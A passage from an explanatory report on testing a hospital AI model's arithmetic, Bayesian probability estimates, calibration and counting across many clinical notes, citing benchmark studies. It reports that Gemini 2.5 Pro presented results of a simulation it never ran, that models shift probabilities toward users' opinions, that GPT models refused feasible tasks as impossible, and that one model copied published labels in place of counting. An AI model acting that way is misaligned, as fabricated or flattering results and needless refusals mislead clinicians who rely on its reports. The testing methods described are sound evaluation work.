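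Still, the hospital should test for this, because records contain typing errors. If Mrs Ahmed's weight appears as 6 kg instead of 60, the formula gives a clearance of 3.5. The assistant should question the weight rather than report that figure. How often it wrongly declines to answer is a separate measurement.

### Written reasoning compared with code

A calculator or a program can do the arithmetic exactly, but the model still has to set up the problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested whether code makes a model less sensitive to new names and numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,000 pairs of original and changed questions from GSM-Symbolic in three ways: by reasoning in words, by writing one program, and by writing a program in steps and seeing the result of each step.

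| Method | Originals correct | Variants correct | Pairs broken | Pairs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Program in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Written reasoning broke least often, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.096). The 1,000 pairs came from 100 templates, so one awkward template could have a large effect. In a question about Allan's corn and cannoli, the code methods failed on 9 of 11 variants and written reasoning on 2. That template may account for about half of the gap in broken pairs between written reasoning and the single program. Its wording is ambiguous, since Allan buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean the cannoli he just bought or all those he now has.

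Code can also carry out the wrong calculation correctly. In another question, Mike has three pen pals, who each send him two five-page letters a week. He answers each letter with one of the same length and takes six minutes to write a page, so he spends 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or 3 hours, writing each week. The step-by-step program answered 6 hours all eight times on the original version, apparently because it counted the letters he received as well as those he wrote. The multiplication was correct each time, and seeing the result of each step did not help because the program ran without errors.

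Changing the question did not cause this mistake. The same method gave the right answer for five of the eight changed versions. A tester who looked only at broken pairs would have missed the mistake.

When every method gives the same answer and it is marked wrong, the tester should check the answer key. All three methods failed every time on a question about filling a 111-foot flower bed. The plants are 1 foot wide with gaps of 1.5 feet, Pat already has 17, and each new one costs $6. The answer in the key is $342, which ignores the width of the plants, while the model usually answered about $162. Taken literally, the question's answer is $168, because exactly 45 plants and 44 gaps fit in 111 feet, so Pat needs 28 more plants.

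Code had little chance to help in the study because the sums were easy enough for Claude Haiku 4.5 to do without it. The hospital's formula involves harder arithmetic, so a calculator is still worthwhile.

### Harder numbers or changed form?

Suppose the hospital assistant gets 99% of its original questions right but only 94% after the tester changes both the wording and the numbers. The fall could come from the new wording or from harder arithmetic. With Mrs Ahmed's original details, the formula starts with 60 × 60. For a woman of 83 who weighs 63.7 kg and has a creatinine of 1.37, the steps are the same but the arithmetic is harder. The formula starts with 57 × 63.7 and gives a clearance of 31.3.

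To separate the two causes, the tester can ask each question in four versions. Here is an invented result:

| | Original numbers | Harder numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | 99% | 95% |
| **Changed wording** | 98% | 94% |

In this case harder numbers account for 4 points of the fall and changed wording for 1. If the last figure were 85% instead of 94%, the two changes together would cause a much larger fall than either does alone.

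To test new numbers without making the arithmetic harder, the tester should match the number of digits, decimal places and carries, and how close the result is to the dosing threshold. The tester can also let the assistant use a calculator. If accuracy then no longer falls on the new numbers, arithmetic was probably the cause. In the re-evaluation by Długosz and colleagues, phi-2's 20-point fall in accuracy remained after they adjusted for the size of the numbers, but disappeared when the model wrote code. Their measure of size was crude because it ignored decimals, fractions and carries.

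A third possibility is contamination. If the original questions were in the model's training data, the first score would be too high.

The remedy depends on the cause of the errors. If the cause is harder numbers, the hospital can make the assistant use a calculator for every dose. If it is changed wording, replacing free text with a form may help.

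## Testing probability

The hospital assistant's second job is to state the probability that a patient has a disease after a positive test. This takes three abilities, and each needs its own test. The assistant has to calculate correctly when it has all the figures. Its probabilities have to be coherent, meaning they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, and calibrated, meaning they match how often the events happen. For example, if the assistant tells each of 100 patients that they have a 30% chance of having the disease, about 30 of them should have it.

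An assistant can have one of these abilities and lack another. Suppose it tells every patient that they have a 50% chance of having pneumonia and a 50% chance of not having it. Those answers are coherent, but if only one patient in ten has pneumonia, they are badly calibrated. Another assistant might correctly apply a formula to the figures in a question, yet give a poor estimate when it has to judge for itself how common the disease is.

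### Calculating from given probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a disease after a test result:

P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(positive)

The vertical bar means "given". P(disease) is the prevalence, the share of similar patients who have the disease. P(positive | disease) is the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive. P(positive) is the share of all these patients who test positive, whether or not they have the disease.

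Suppose the prevalence is 1%, the sensitivity is 90%, and 9% of people without the disease also test positive. The probability of disease after one positive result is

0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 = 9.2%.

It may be easier to picture 10,000 people. Of the 100 who have the disease, 90 test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't, 891 test positive. That makes 981 positive results, and only 90 come from people with the disease.

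If all 981 people take a second, independent test with the same accuracy, 81 of the 90 with the disease test positive again, and so do about 80 of the 891 without it. The probability of disease after two positive tests is 81 ÷ 161, or 50.3%.

Base-rate neglect means ignoring the prevalence, which in this example would produce an answer of about 90% after one test. People make the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, in a group where 1% of women have breast cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but physicians sometimes give the 80% sensitivity as the answer. Many textbooks contain this problem, so a tester should use new figures.

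The figures should also show which mistake the model made. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%, several different mistakes lead to an answer of 90% or 91%. A prevalence of 5%, a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% work better:

| Answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 24% | None |
| 60% | Reporting the sensitivity |
| 86% | Treating disease and no disease as equally likely before the test |
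| 90% | Reporting the share of people without the disease who test negative |
| 3% | Reporting the chance that a patient both has the disease and tests positive |

The tester can then change only the prevalence. At 1% the correct answer falls to 5.7%, while a model that ignores prevalence will give the same answer as before. At 20% the correct answer is 60%, the same as the sensitivity, so a model that ignores prevalence would pass. Some items should omit the prevalence and have "cannot be determined" as the correct answer.

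A tester needs a different item to check whether a model wrongly assumes independence. Two positive results often share a cause. If an unusual antibody in a patient's blood causes one false positive, it will probably cause another. A tester could keep the original figures and add that 60% of people with one false positive get another, while 90% of people with the disease test positive again. About 535 of the 891 people with one false positive then get a second, and 81 people with the disease test positive twice, so the correct answer is 81 ÷ 616, or 13.2%. A model that assumes independence will get 50.3%. Each such item should be paired with one stating that the tests are independent, because a model that discounts every second test would otherwise pass.

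The hospital assistant also has to choose the right prevalence. If 1% of people at a routine clinic have the disease, a patient who tests positive there has a 9.2% chance of having it. In an emergency department where 20% of the patients tested have the disease, that chance is 71%. The calculation is the same in both settings, so a tester should check separately which group's prevalence the assistant uses.

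Ordinary software can apply Bayes' rule instead. *MoBayes* (2026) paired a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, with a separate program that updated the probabilities of 49 diseases, and compared the pair with the larger GPT-5.4 alone. The larger model did much worse on the rarest third of the diseases, while the pair did about equally well on common and rare ones. The researchers blame the model's training text, which mentions common diseases more often. They measured how often each system chose the right diagnosis, but a system can choose correctly while stating the wrong probability.

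### Coherence and Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a patient has an infection and 0.5 that the patient doesn't. Exactly one of these must be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1.

Someone who believed both probabilities would consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the patient has an infection, and $0.50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if not. Together the two tickets cost $1.10 and pay $1, so the buyer loses 10 cents either way. If the probabilities added up to 0.9, the same person would lose 10 cents by selling both tickets.

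Nobody has to place the bets. If they would guarantee a loss, the tester knows that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, even without knowing whether the patient has an infection.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. They wrote 30 scenarios about future events. In ten, they asked for the probabilities of an event and its opposite. In another ten, they asked about six events that each included the next, such as a share price falling below $150, below $140 and so on. In the last ten, they asked about the same event in two wordings. They put every question to the models twice, once in its own conversation and once in the same conversation as the related questions.

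Here are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers from separate conversations:

| Rule | One question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins: 55% |
| A narrower event is no more likely than a broader one | Nvidia's shares close below $150 on some day in 2026: 80% | They close below $140: 90% |
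| Wording makes no difference | At least 1,000 people die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

In separate conversations, each model broke almost every one of these rules in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules but that nothing keeps their answers consistent across conversations.

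Coherent probabilities may be easy to produce within a conversation. A model that can see it gave an event a 50% chance only has to subtract that from 100% to get the chance that the event won't happen. This makes the two answers coherent without making either more accurate.

The count also treats all violations alike, regardless of size. Gemini gave 35% for a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and 88% for no blockade, but answers of 30% and 71% would also have counted as a violation. Because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, some small violations may be due to chance. A few of the paired wordings also weren't quite equivalent, since a court can "block" a rule temporarily without "striking it down".

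The results from separate conversations matter more for the hospital. In the morning, a doctor might ask for the chance that a patient has a blood clot, and in the afternoon a nurse might ask for the chance that the patient has none. The tester should ask each such question several times, in new conversations, and record the size of the gaps. If they are too large, the hospital could store the assistant's first estimate in the patient's record and have the assistant read it before answering again. Filbry and colleagues recommend something similar for AI systems that do scientific research.

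### Updating on new evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models change their probabilities by the right amount when they get new evidence. They invented worlds of fictional proteins, so no model could have seen the answers in training. A model received a starting probability for each of eight proteins, the formulas linking proteins to measurements, and the results of up to six experiments. It then had to give an updated probability for each protein, which the researchers compared with the one from Bayes' rule.

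In a smaller example, four proteins were equally likely at the start. One measurement was about 29 times as likely for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two. The correct probabilities were therefore 29/30, or 96.7%, for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning mode, and the correct figures with it.

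To measure such gaps, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possibility, it multiplies the correct probability p by ln(p ÷ q), where q is the model's probability, and adds up the results. If the two sets of probabilities match, the total is 0. For Gemma's answer without reasoning, it is

0.967 × ln(0.967 ÷ 0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033 ÷ 0.357) = 0.32.

The measure penalises a model most for ruling out something that is still possible. If a protein's correct probability is 26% and a model gives it one in a million, that protein alone adds more than 3 to the total.

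The other task was Twenty Questions, with animals as the answers. It had no outside standard, so the researchers checked whether each model's overall probabilities followed from its own answers to the individual questions.

Without reasoning, all five models in this part of the study drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, the probability they assigned to the true answer was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that assigned by an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments.

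Reasoning mode closed most of the gap for the three models that have it. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner on the proteins and stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. The remaining errors on the proteins were arithmetic slips and answers that broke off early. The models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers, which would be expensive for a hospital that asks hundreds of questions a day.

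### An invented simulation

A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random cases and calculates how well each protein explains the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose this method, but it could not run code, so it described a simulation it had not run and reported made-up results.

When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations instead and ruled out two proteins that were still quite likely. When they let it run Python, it wrote and ran a real simulation with a million draws for each protein. The table shows its probabilities for one problem:

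| Protein | Reference answer | Invented simulation | Rough approximation | Real simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

The reference answer also comes from a simulation, so the small differences in the last column may be random noise. Over all 40 runs, using code reduced the model's average error to nearly zero.

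The zeros would be especially harmful in a diagnosis. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the strength of the new evidence, so a disease given a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the later test results. The invented simulation is a silent error because its results look as precise as real ones. A tester can catch it by checking the system's logs for a record that the code ran. On the same kind of problem, Gemma 4 31B went straight to an approximation without inventing a simulation.

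In every protein task, the model received the correct starting probabilities and formulas. A good result therefore shows that a model can calculate an updated probability, but not that it can supply the right figures for how common a disease is or how accurate a test is.

### Why studies of updating disagree

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 report less favourable results, partly because many tested smaller models or gave them no chance to reason. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to about 14 billion parameters that had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

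In one example, the text said that the writer prefers "social observers", and the researchers measured how much this raised the probability that the writer's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. They compared two quantities:

- The expected update is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model considers the evidence under one possibility than under the other.
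- The observed update is the change in the logarithm of the odds between the two possibilities after the model reads the evidence.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over 6,460 examples, between how much a model's probabilities change given new evidence and how much they should change under Bayes' rule. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, and it correlated strongly with model size (r = 0.906).

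A model whose updates were always exactly half the correct size would still have a coefficient of 1, so Imran and colleagues also measured the slope, which is 1 for correct updates. The slope was below 1 for every model, and 0.48 for the Qwen model. At that slope, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 3.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and asked each model to predict the next flip. For someone who initially considers every bias equally likely, the correct probability of heads is (1 + heads so far) ÷ (2 + flips so far). After 8 heads in 10 flips, that is 9/12, or 75%. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' predictions often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

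The wording of the question may explain some of the overshooting. The researchers treated the model's probability of answering "heads" as its estimate of how often the coin lands heads. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is heads every time, so a model that always answered "heads" would be following the instructions sensibly. Testers who want the model's estimate of a probability should therefore ask for it directly.

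Samanta and colleagues also had simulated patients describe their symptoms, some exaggerating them and others playing them down. The models had to assign each patient one of four levels of urgency, and they tended to move patients from the middle levels towards the extremes. This task had no exact reference answer.

A tester who has no reference answer can check whether a model's updated probability matches the one implied by its other estimates. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) did this in *BASIL* for moral judgements, cultural norms and how conversations would end. Suppose the hospital assistant gives a 20% chance of a clot before a scan, and estimates that the scan would look abnormal in 60% of patients with a clot and 20% of patients without one. These figures imply a 43% chance of a clot after an abnormal scan. If the assistant gives 70% when asked for that probability directly,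 its answers are inconsistent.

Atwell and colleagues then added someone's opinion to the question. When the opinion came from the user, the models shifted their probabilities towards it further than the evidence justified. Because an opinion can be evidence, especially if it comes from a doctor who has examined the patient, the researchers also attributed the same opinion to an unnamed third person. The hospital could ask each question with no opinion, with "a colleague thinks it's a clot" and with "I think it's a clot", and compare the answers.

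Agreement with a model's own estimates can also be misleading. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that probabilities from GPT-4o and a Claude model generally matched those implied by their own earlier answers. But in one experiment, each model treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two explanations in more than 95% of its answers. That forces the updated probability of the other explanation to 100%, so we can learn little from the match about how the models handle uncertain evidence.

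The most recent models can still be sensitive to wording. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on sentences that should make a conclusion more or less likely. In every set-up, the probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. Changing "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the set-ups. Giving hearsay less weight is reasonable, but in several set-ups the hearsay wording also made movement in the wrong direction more common. Jhang doesn't judge whether the probabilities moved by the right amount, because the data gave only the direction in which they should move.

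A model's stated probability may also leave out information that affects its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Knowing the decision as well as the probability helped predict whether the patient had the condition, though only a little for the strongest models. It would not have helped if the probability had contained everything relevant. If the assistant gives a 5% chance of a clot but recommends treating it anyway, it may be using information that the 5% does not reflect, or it may just be giving a lot of weight to the danger of a missed clot.

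Everyday judgements are harder to grade because nobody knows the correct probabilities. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 25–30 people for each of 210 everyday inferences. Eight reasoning models gave different patterns of answers from people, but these differences are not necessarily errors.

### Calibration and the Brier score

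A tester can measure calibration only with events whose outcomes are known. Here these are outside events, such as whether a patient has a disease, rather than whether the model's own answer is right. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose the assistant gives four patients these probabilities of having pneumonia:

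| Patient | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.42, so the Brier score is 0.105. Predicting 50% for every patient would score 0.25, and predicting 25%, the share of these patients who had pneumonia, would score 0.1875.

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). One who says 100% will average 0.30, which is worse.

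A single outcome is weak evidence about calibration, because a patient with a 10% chance of disease may still have it. The tester has to group patients with similar stated probabilities and count how many had the disease. If the assistant gives ten patients a 70% chance and only five have the disease, that could easily be luck, since five or fewer would have it 15% of the time even if 70% were right. If only 50 out of 100 have it, the assistant is almost certainly overconfident, because the chance of a result that low would be less than 1 in 10,000 if 70% were right.

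Testing low probabilities takes even more patients. If the assistant gives each of 300 patients a 1% chance of having the disease, about 3 should have it. But if the real chance were 2%, 3 or fewer would still have it about 15% of the time. Outcomes can also be linked, as when a flu outbreak raises everyone's risk in the same month, so the tester should include patients from different seasons.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may be useless. If 10% of patients have a disease, an assistant that gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which patients to treat. Its Brier score is 0.09. A more useful assistant might give a tenth of the patients an 82% chance and the rest a 2% chance. If both figures are right, it is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.032. The tester should therefore compare the assistant's score with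 the score from giving every patient the average risk.

### AI and human forecasters

Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Scott Alexander points out in his July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record of predicting that the sun will rise is unimpressive. The fairest comparison is between forecasters who answer the same questions.

The forecasting website Metaculus has made such comparisons since 2024. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, and does the same for the ten best AI systems, or bots. It uses its own scoring rule instead of the Brier score. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative number means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's scores per question:

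| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals led by only 0.26 points in the summer, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally good. For the spring, when the teams shared 99 questions, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is compatible with a modest lead for the professionals or a smaller one for the bots.

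The choice of bots also affects the result. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

ForecastBench, another public test, gave a similar result in July. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

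Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price, which works as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the price and 442 had done worse. A system that copied the price would have scored better than most of them without adding any information. A hospital assistant could likewise score well by repeating a risk estimate that a doctor had written in the notes. The tester should remove such estimates or check whether the assistant improves on them.

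Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters equal to or better than the best people on standard questions, but asks how well this success carries over to other kinds, such as conditional questions. An example is how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Doctors routinely ask conditional questions, such as how likely a patient is to bleed if given a blood thinner. The best forecasting systems also search for news and often combine several models, so their results don't show how well a single model would estimate a patient's risk from a chart.

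The hospital can test the assistant's probabilities on its own past patients. It would give the assistant each chart as it stood before the diagnosis, ask for a probability, and compare the answers with what doctors later found. The tester has to remove later clues, such as an order for the drug that treats the disease. Patients who never had a confirming test are also a problem, because nobody knows whether they had the disease. If doctors ordered that test only for patients who looked very ill, the hospital's findings may not apply to the rest.

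## Testing counts and summaries across many documents

The hospital assistant may need only one note to find out whether Mrs Ahmed fell last month. To count every fall on the wards, it has to find all the notes that describe one, decide what each note means, count each fall once and add up the results. This is aggregation, the assistant's third job. A mistake on any note can make the total wrong, and nobody can see the mistake from the total alone.

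### How small labelling errors distort a count

Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 notes, 20 of which each describe a different adverse event, and labels every note "event" or "no event". As with a blood test, its sensitivity is the share of event notes it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of other notes it labels correctly. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, the number of events it reports will be about

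20 × 0.95 + 980 × 0.02 = 19 + 19.6 = 38.6.

The assistant labels 97.9% of the notes correctly and still reports 39 events, almost twice the true number. Event notes are so rare that a 2% error rate on the other notes produces about as many false events as real ones.

The same error rates have a different effect when events are more common:

| True events in 1,000 notes | Events found | False events | Reported total |
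|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| 286 | 272 | 14 | 286 |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 485 |

If the practice notes happened to contain 286 events, the total would be exactly right even though about 29 labels were wrong. The practice notes should therefore include a set with the same share of events as the hospital's real notes.

These errors also distort comparisons over time. If events fall from 20 in March to 10 in April, with 1,000 notes in each month, the assistant will report about 39 and then 29. The report will show a drop of about a quarter when harm to patients has actually halved.

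A tester who knows the error rates can correct the total. The tester subtracts the false events expected if no note described an event (1,000 × 0.02 = 20), then divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.93 here. This gives (38.6 − 20) ÷ 0.93 = 20. However, chance alone would typically move this estimate by about 5 events in either direction. If the specificity were really 97%, the same correction, still assuming 98%, would give 31. A safety team also still wouldn't know which patients came to harm, because the formula corrects only the total.

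### Testing the labels and the count separately

A wrong total doesn't show whether the assistant misread the notes or lost count. To find out, the tester can run the same notes in three ways: one note at a time, with ordinary software adding up the labels; all together with the correct labels attached; and all together without labels, as in real use. Here are some invented results for a set with 20 events:

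| One at a time | Together, correct labels attached | Together, no labels | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 20 | 39 | Labelling |
| 20 | 14 | 14 | Counting |
| 20 | 20 | 14 | Labelling gets worse when there are many notes |

The tester should compare individual labels as well as totals, because missed events and false ones can cancel out in a total. The tester should also test duplicate detection separately, by giving the assistant pairs of notes and asking whether both describe the same event. Some pairs should describe two different falls by the same patient, because otherwise an assistant that treats every pair as a duplicate would pass.

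The next step is to start with an easy set of notes and make it harder in one respect at a time:

| What changes | Easy set | Harder sets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 100 | 1,000 or 5,000 |
| Length of each note | 100 words | 500 or 2,000 words |
| Share of notes with an event | 20% | 2%, or none |
| Duplicates | None | Two nurses write up the same fall |
| Conflicts | None | A later note says the patient sat down and did not fall |
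| Question | How many falls were there? | How many extra days in hospital did falls cause? Which kind of event was most common? Did falls increase from March to April? |

Adding notes also adds text, so the tester should compare 1,000 notes of 100 words with 100 notes of 1,000 words, since both sets total 100,000 words. If the model makes errors only on the 1,000 notes, the problem is the number of notes rather than the amount of text.

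As in the arithmetic tests, the numbers should be chosen so that each mistake gives a different wrong answer. Suppose a set has 20 real falls, 5 of which appear in two notes, and 3 further reports that are withdrawn in later notes. An assistant that counts the duplicates will answer 25, one that ignores the corrections will answer 23, and one that does both will answer 28. Some notes should also mention falls without reporting one, such as "high risk of falls" or "no falls overnight", because these phrases are likely sources of false counts.

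### OOLONG

The best-known public test of this skill is *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), which has two parts. The synthetic part uses ten collections of short texts that people had already sorted into categories, such as text messages labeled as spam or ordinary, and news stories labeled by topic. Bertsch and colleagues gave each text a date and a user number, removed the category labels, and joined the texts into documents of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. A model has to work out the categories and then answer questions such as which label is most common, which user sent the most spam, or whether spam became more common after a certain date. This part has 400 test questions at each document length.

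The other part uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans have recorded the dice rolls and magic spells in each episode, and their records serve as an answer key. The questions cover between one and 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens.

This table gives scores out of 100 on the synthetic part (K means thousand). A text of 128K tokens is about as long as 1,000 notes of 100 words each.

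| Model | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to score above 50 at 128K. Questions about dates and changes over time were the hardest.

To see whether labelling or counting caused the errors, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label for every text. Scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer documents. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is finding and combining the information, not classifying it.

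That conclusion may not apply to a hospital, because the researchers deliberately chose texts that are easy to classify and removed any that two weaker models both misclassified (less than 1% of each collection). Deciding whether a nurse's note describes an adverse event is harder than recognising spam, so correct labels might help the hospital's assistant much more than they did the models in the study.

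### What the score does to large counts

OOLONG gives partial credit for numerical answers. The score is 0.75 to the power of the error, so an answer off by 1 scores 0.75, one off by 2 scores 0.56, and one off by 10 scores 0.06. The assistant that reports 39 events instead of 20 would score 0.004.

The rule ignores the size of the true count. Reporting 4 events instead of 2 scores 0.56, while reporting 2,990 instead of 3,000 scores only 0.06. This makes long documents look harder than they are. The spam collection averages 57 tokens a message, so an 8K document holds about 130 messages and a 128K document about 2,100. If half are spam and a model's count is 1% too low, it will be off by about 1 in the short document and score 0.75, but off by about 10 in the long one and score around 0.05. Part of the drop in counting scores as documents get longer therefore comes from the scoring rule, which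 doesn't affect questions with a label, user or date as the answer.

An average score may also not show how large the errors are. A score of 0.75 could mean that every answer was off by 1, or that three-quarters were exact and the rest were far off. The hospital should report the share of exact totals and the typical error, both as a number of events and as a percentage.

### Running out of space and refusing

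Many low scores on OOLONG came from missing answers. Models have a limit on how much they can write, including their reasoning, and a model that labels every text in writing can reach the limit before it gives a total. With inputs of 256K tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to answer 64% of the synthetic questions for this reason, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 45%. The small reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored zero at every input length from 8K to 128K because it almost always reached its limit, even though it could write up to 256K tokens.

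DeepSeek-R1 had the same problem. Bertsch and colleagues had 2,400 of its responses classified by another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which labeled 56.3% as containing no answer. Luna's labels matched people's 85–96% of the time on a small sample. A higher reasoning setting helped GPT-5-nano only on documents shorter than about 64K tokens.

On OOLONG, GPT models sometimes refused to answer, describing the task as impossible. At 256K tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or about 37% of the total. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of the total. GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, but GPT-5 has a far higher overall score. Testers should record right, wrong and missing answers separately, because a refusal wastes time but a wrong total may go unnoticed.

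The hospital can estimate in advance whether an assistant will reach its output limit. If the assistant writes 30 tokens about each of 1,000 notes, it needs 30,000 tokens before it starts adding. A limit of 16,000 tokens would cut it off about halfway through the notes.

### Scores of later models

Newer models still lose accuracy as documents get longer. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 on newly generated OOLONG questions and on RULER, an older test that mostly involves finding facts hidden in long texts:

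| Test | 10K tokens | 40K tokens | 160K tokens | 320K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| OOLONG, synthetic | 71.8 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 47.9 |

A hospital that relied on the RULER scores would conclude that length made no difference. The OOLONG figures come from only 30 questions at each length, so small differences mean little, but the overall decline is large.

Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, report that Claude Opus 4.6's score fell below 20 on the longest documents when it worked without tools. They tested it on one OOLONG collection, as a comparison for their own product. Their records also show contamination. In one run with tools, the model recognised the public dataset behind the question, matched all 3,182 items to the published labels and took the count from there. The researchers excluded such runs, but they could not check the runs without tools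 because they had no record of the model's reasoning, so its true score without tools may have been even lower.

Factors other than length also make these tasks difficult. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic documents at 128K tokens and made the tasks harder in other ways. The leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, did well on several of the easiest versions, but every model's performance dropped sharply as the difficulty increased. All three models now have successors.

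### Finding one fact compared with combining many

RIKER compares how well models answer questions about one business document and questions about many, using the same set of documents. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) filled a database with invented people, properties and contracts, then used templates to turn it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The database supplies exact answers to both kinds of question, such as the rent in one lease or the total rent a landlord receives. Because the same people appear throughout, the documents are consistent with one another.

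Here are the percentages of correct answers for two of the models:

| Model and task | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, one document | 91.4% | 94.0% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, many documents | 92.6% | 80.8% | 59.6% |
| Mistral Large 3, one document | 90.2% | 89.4% | 80.5% |
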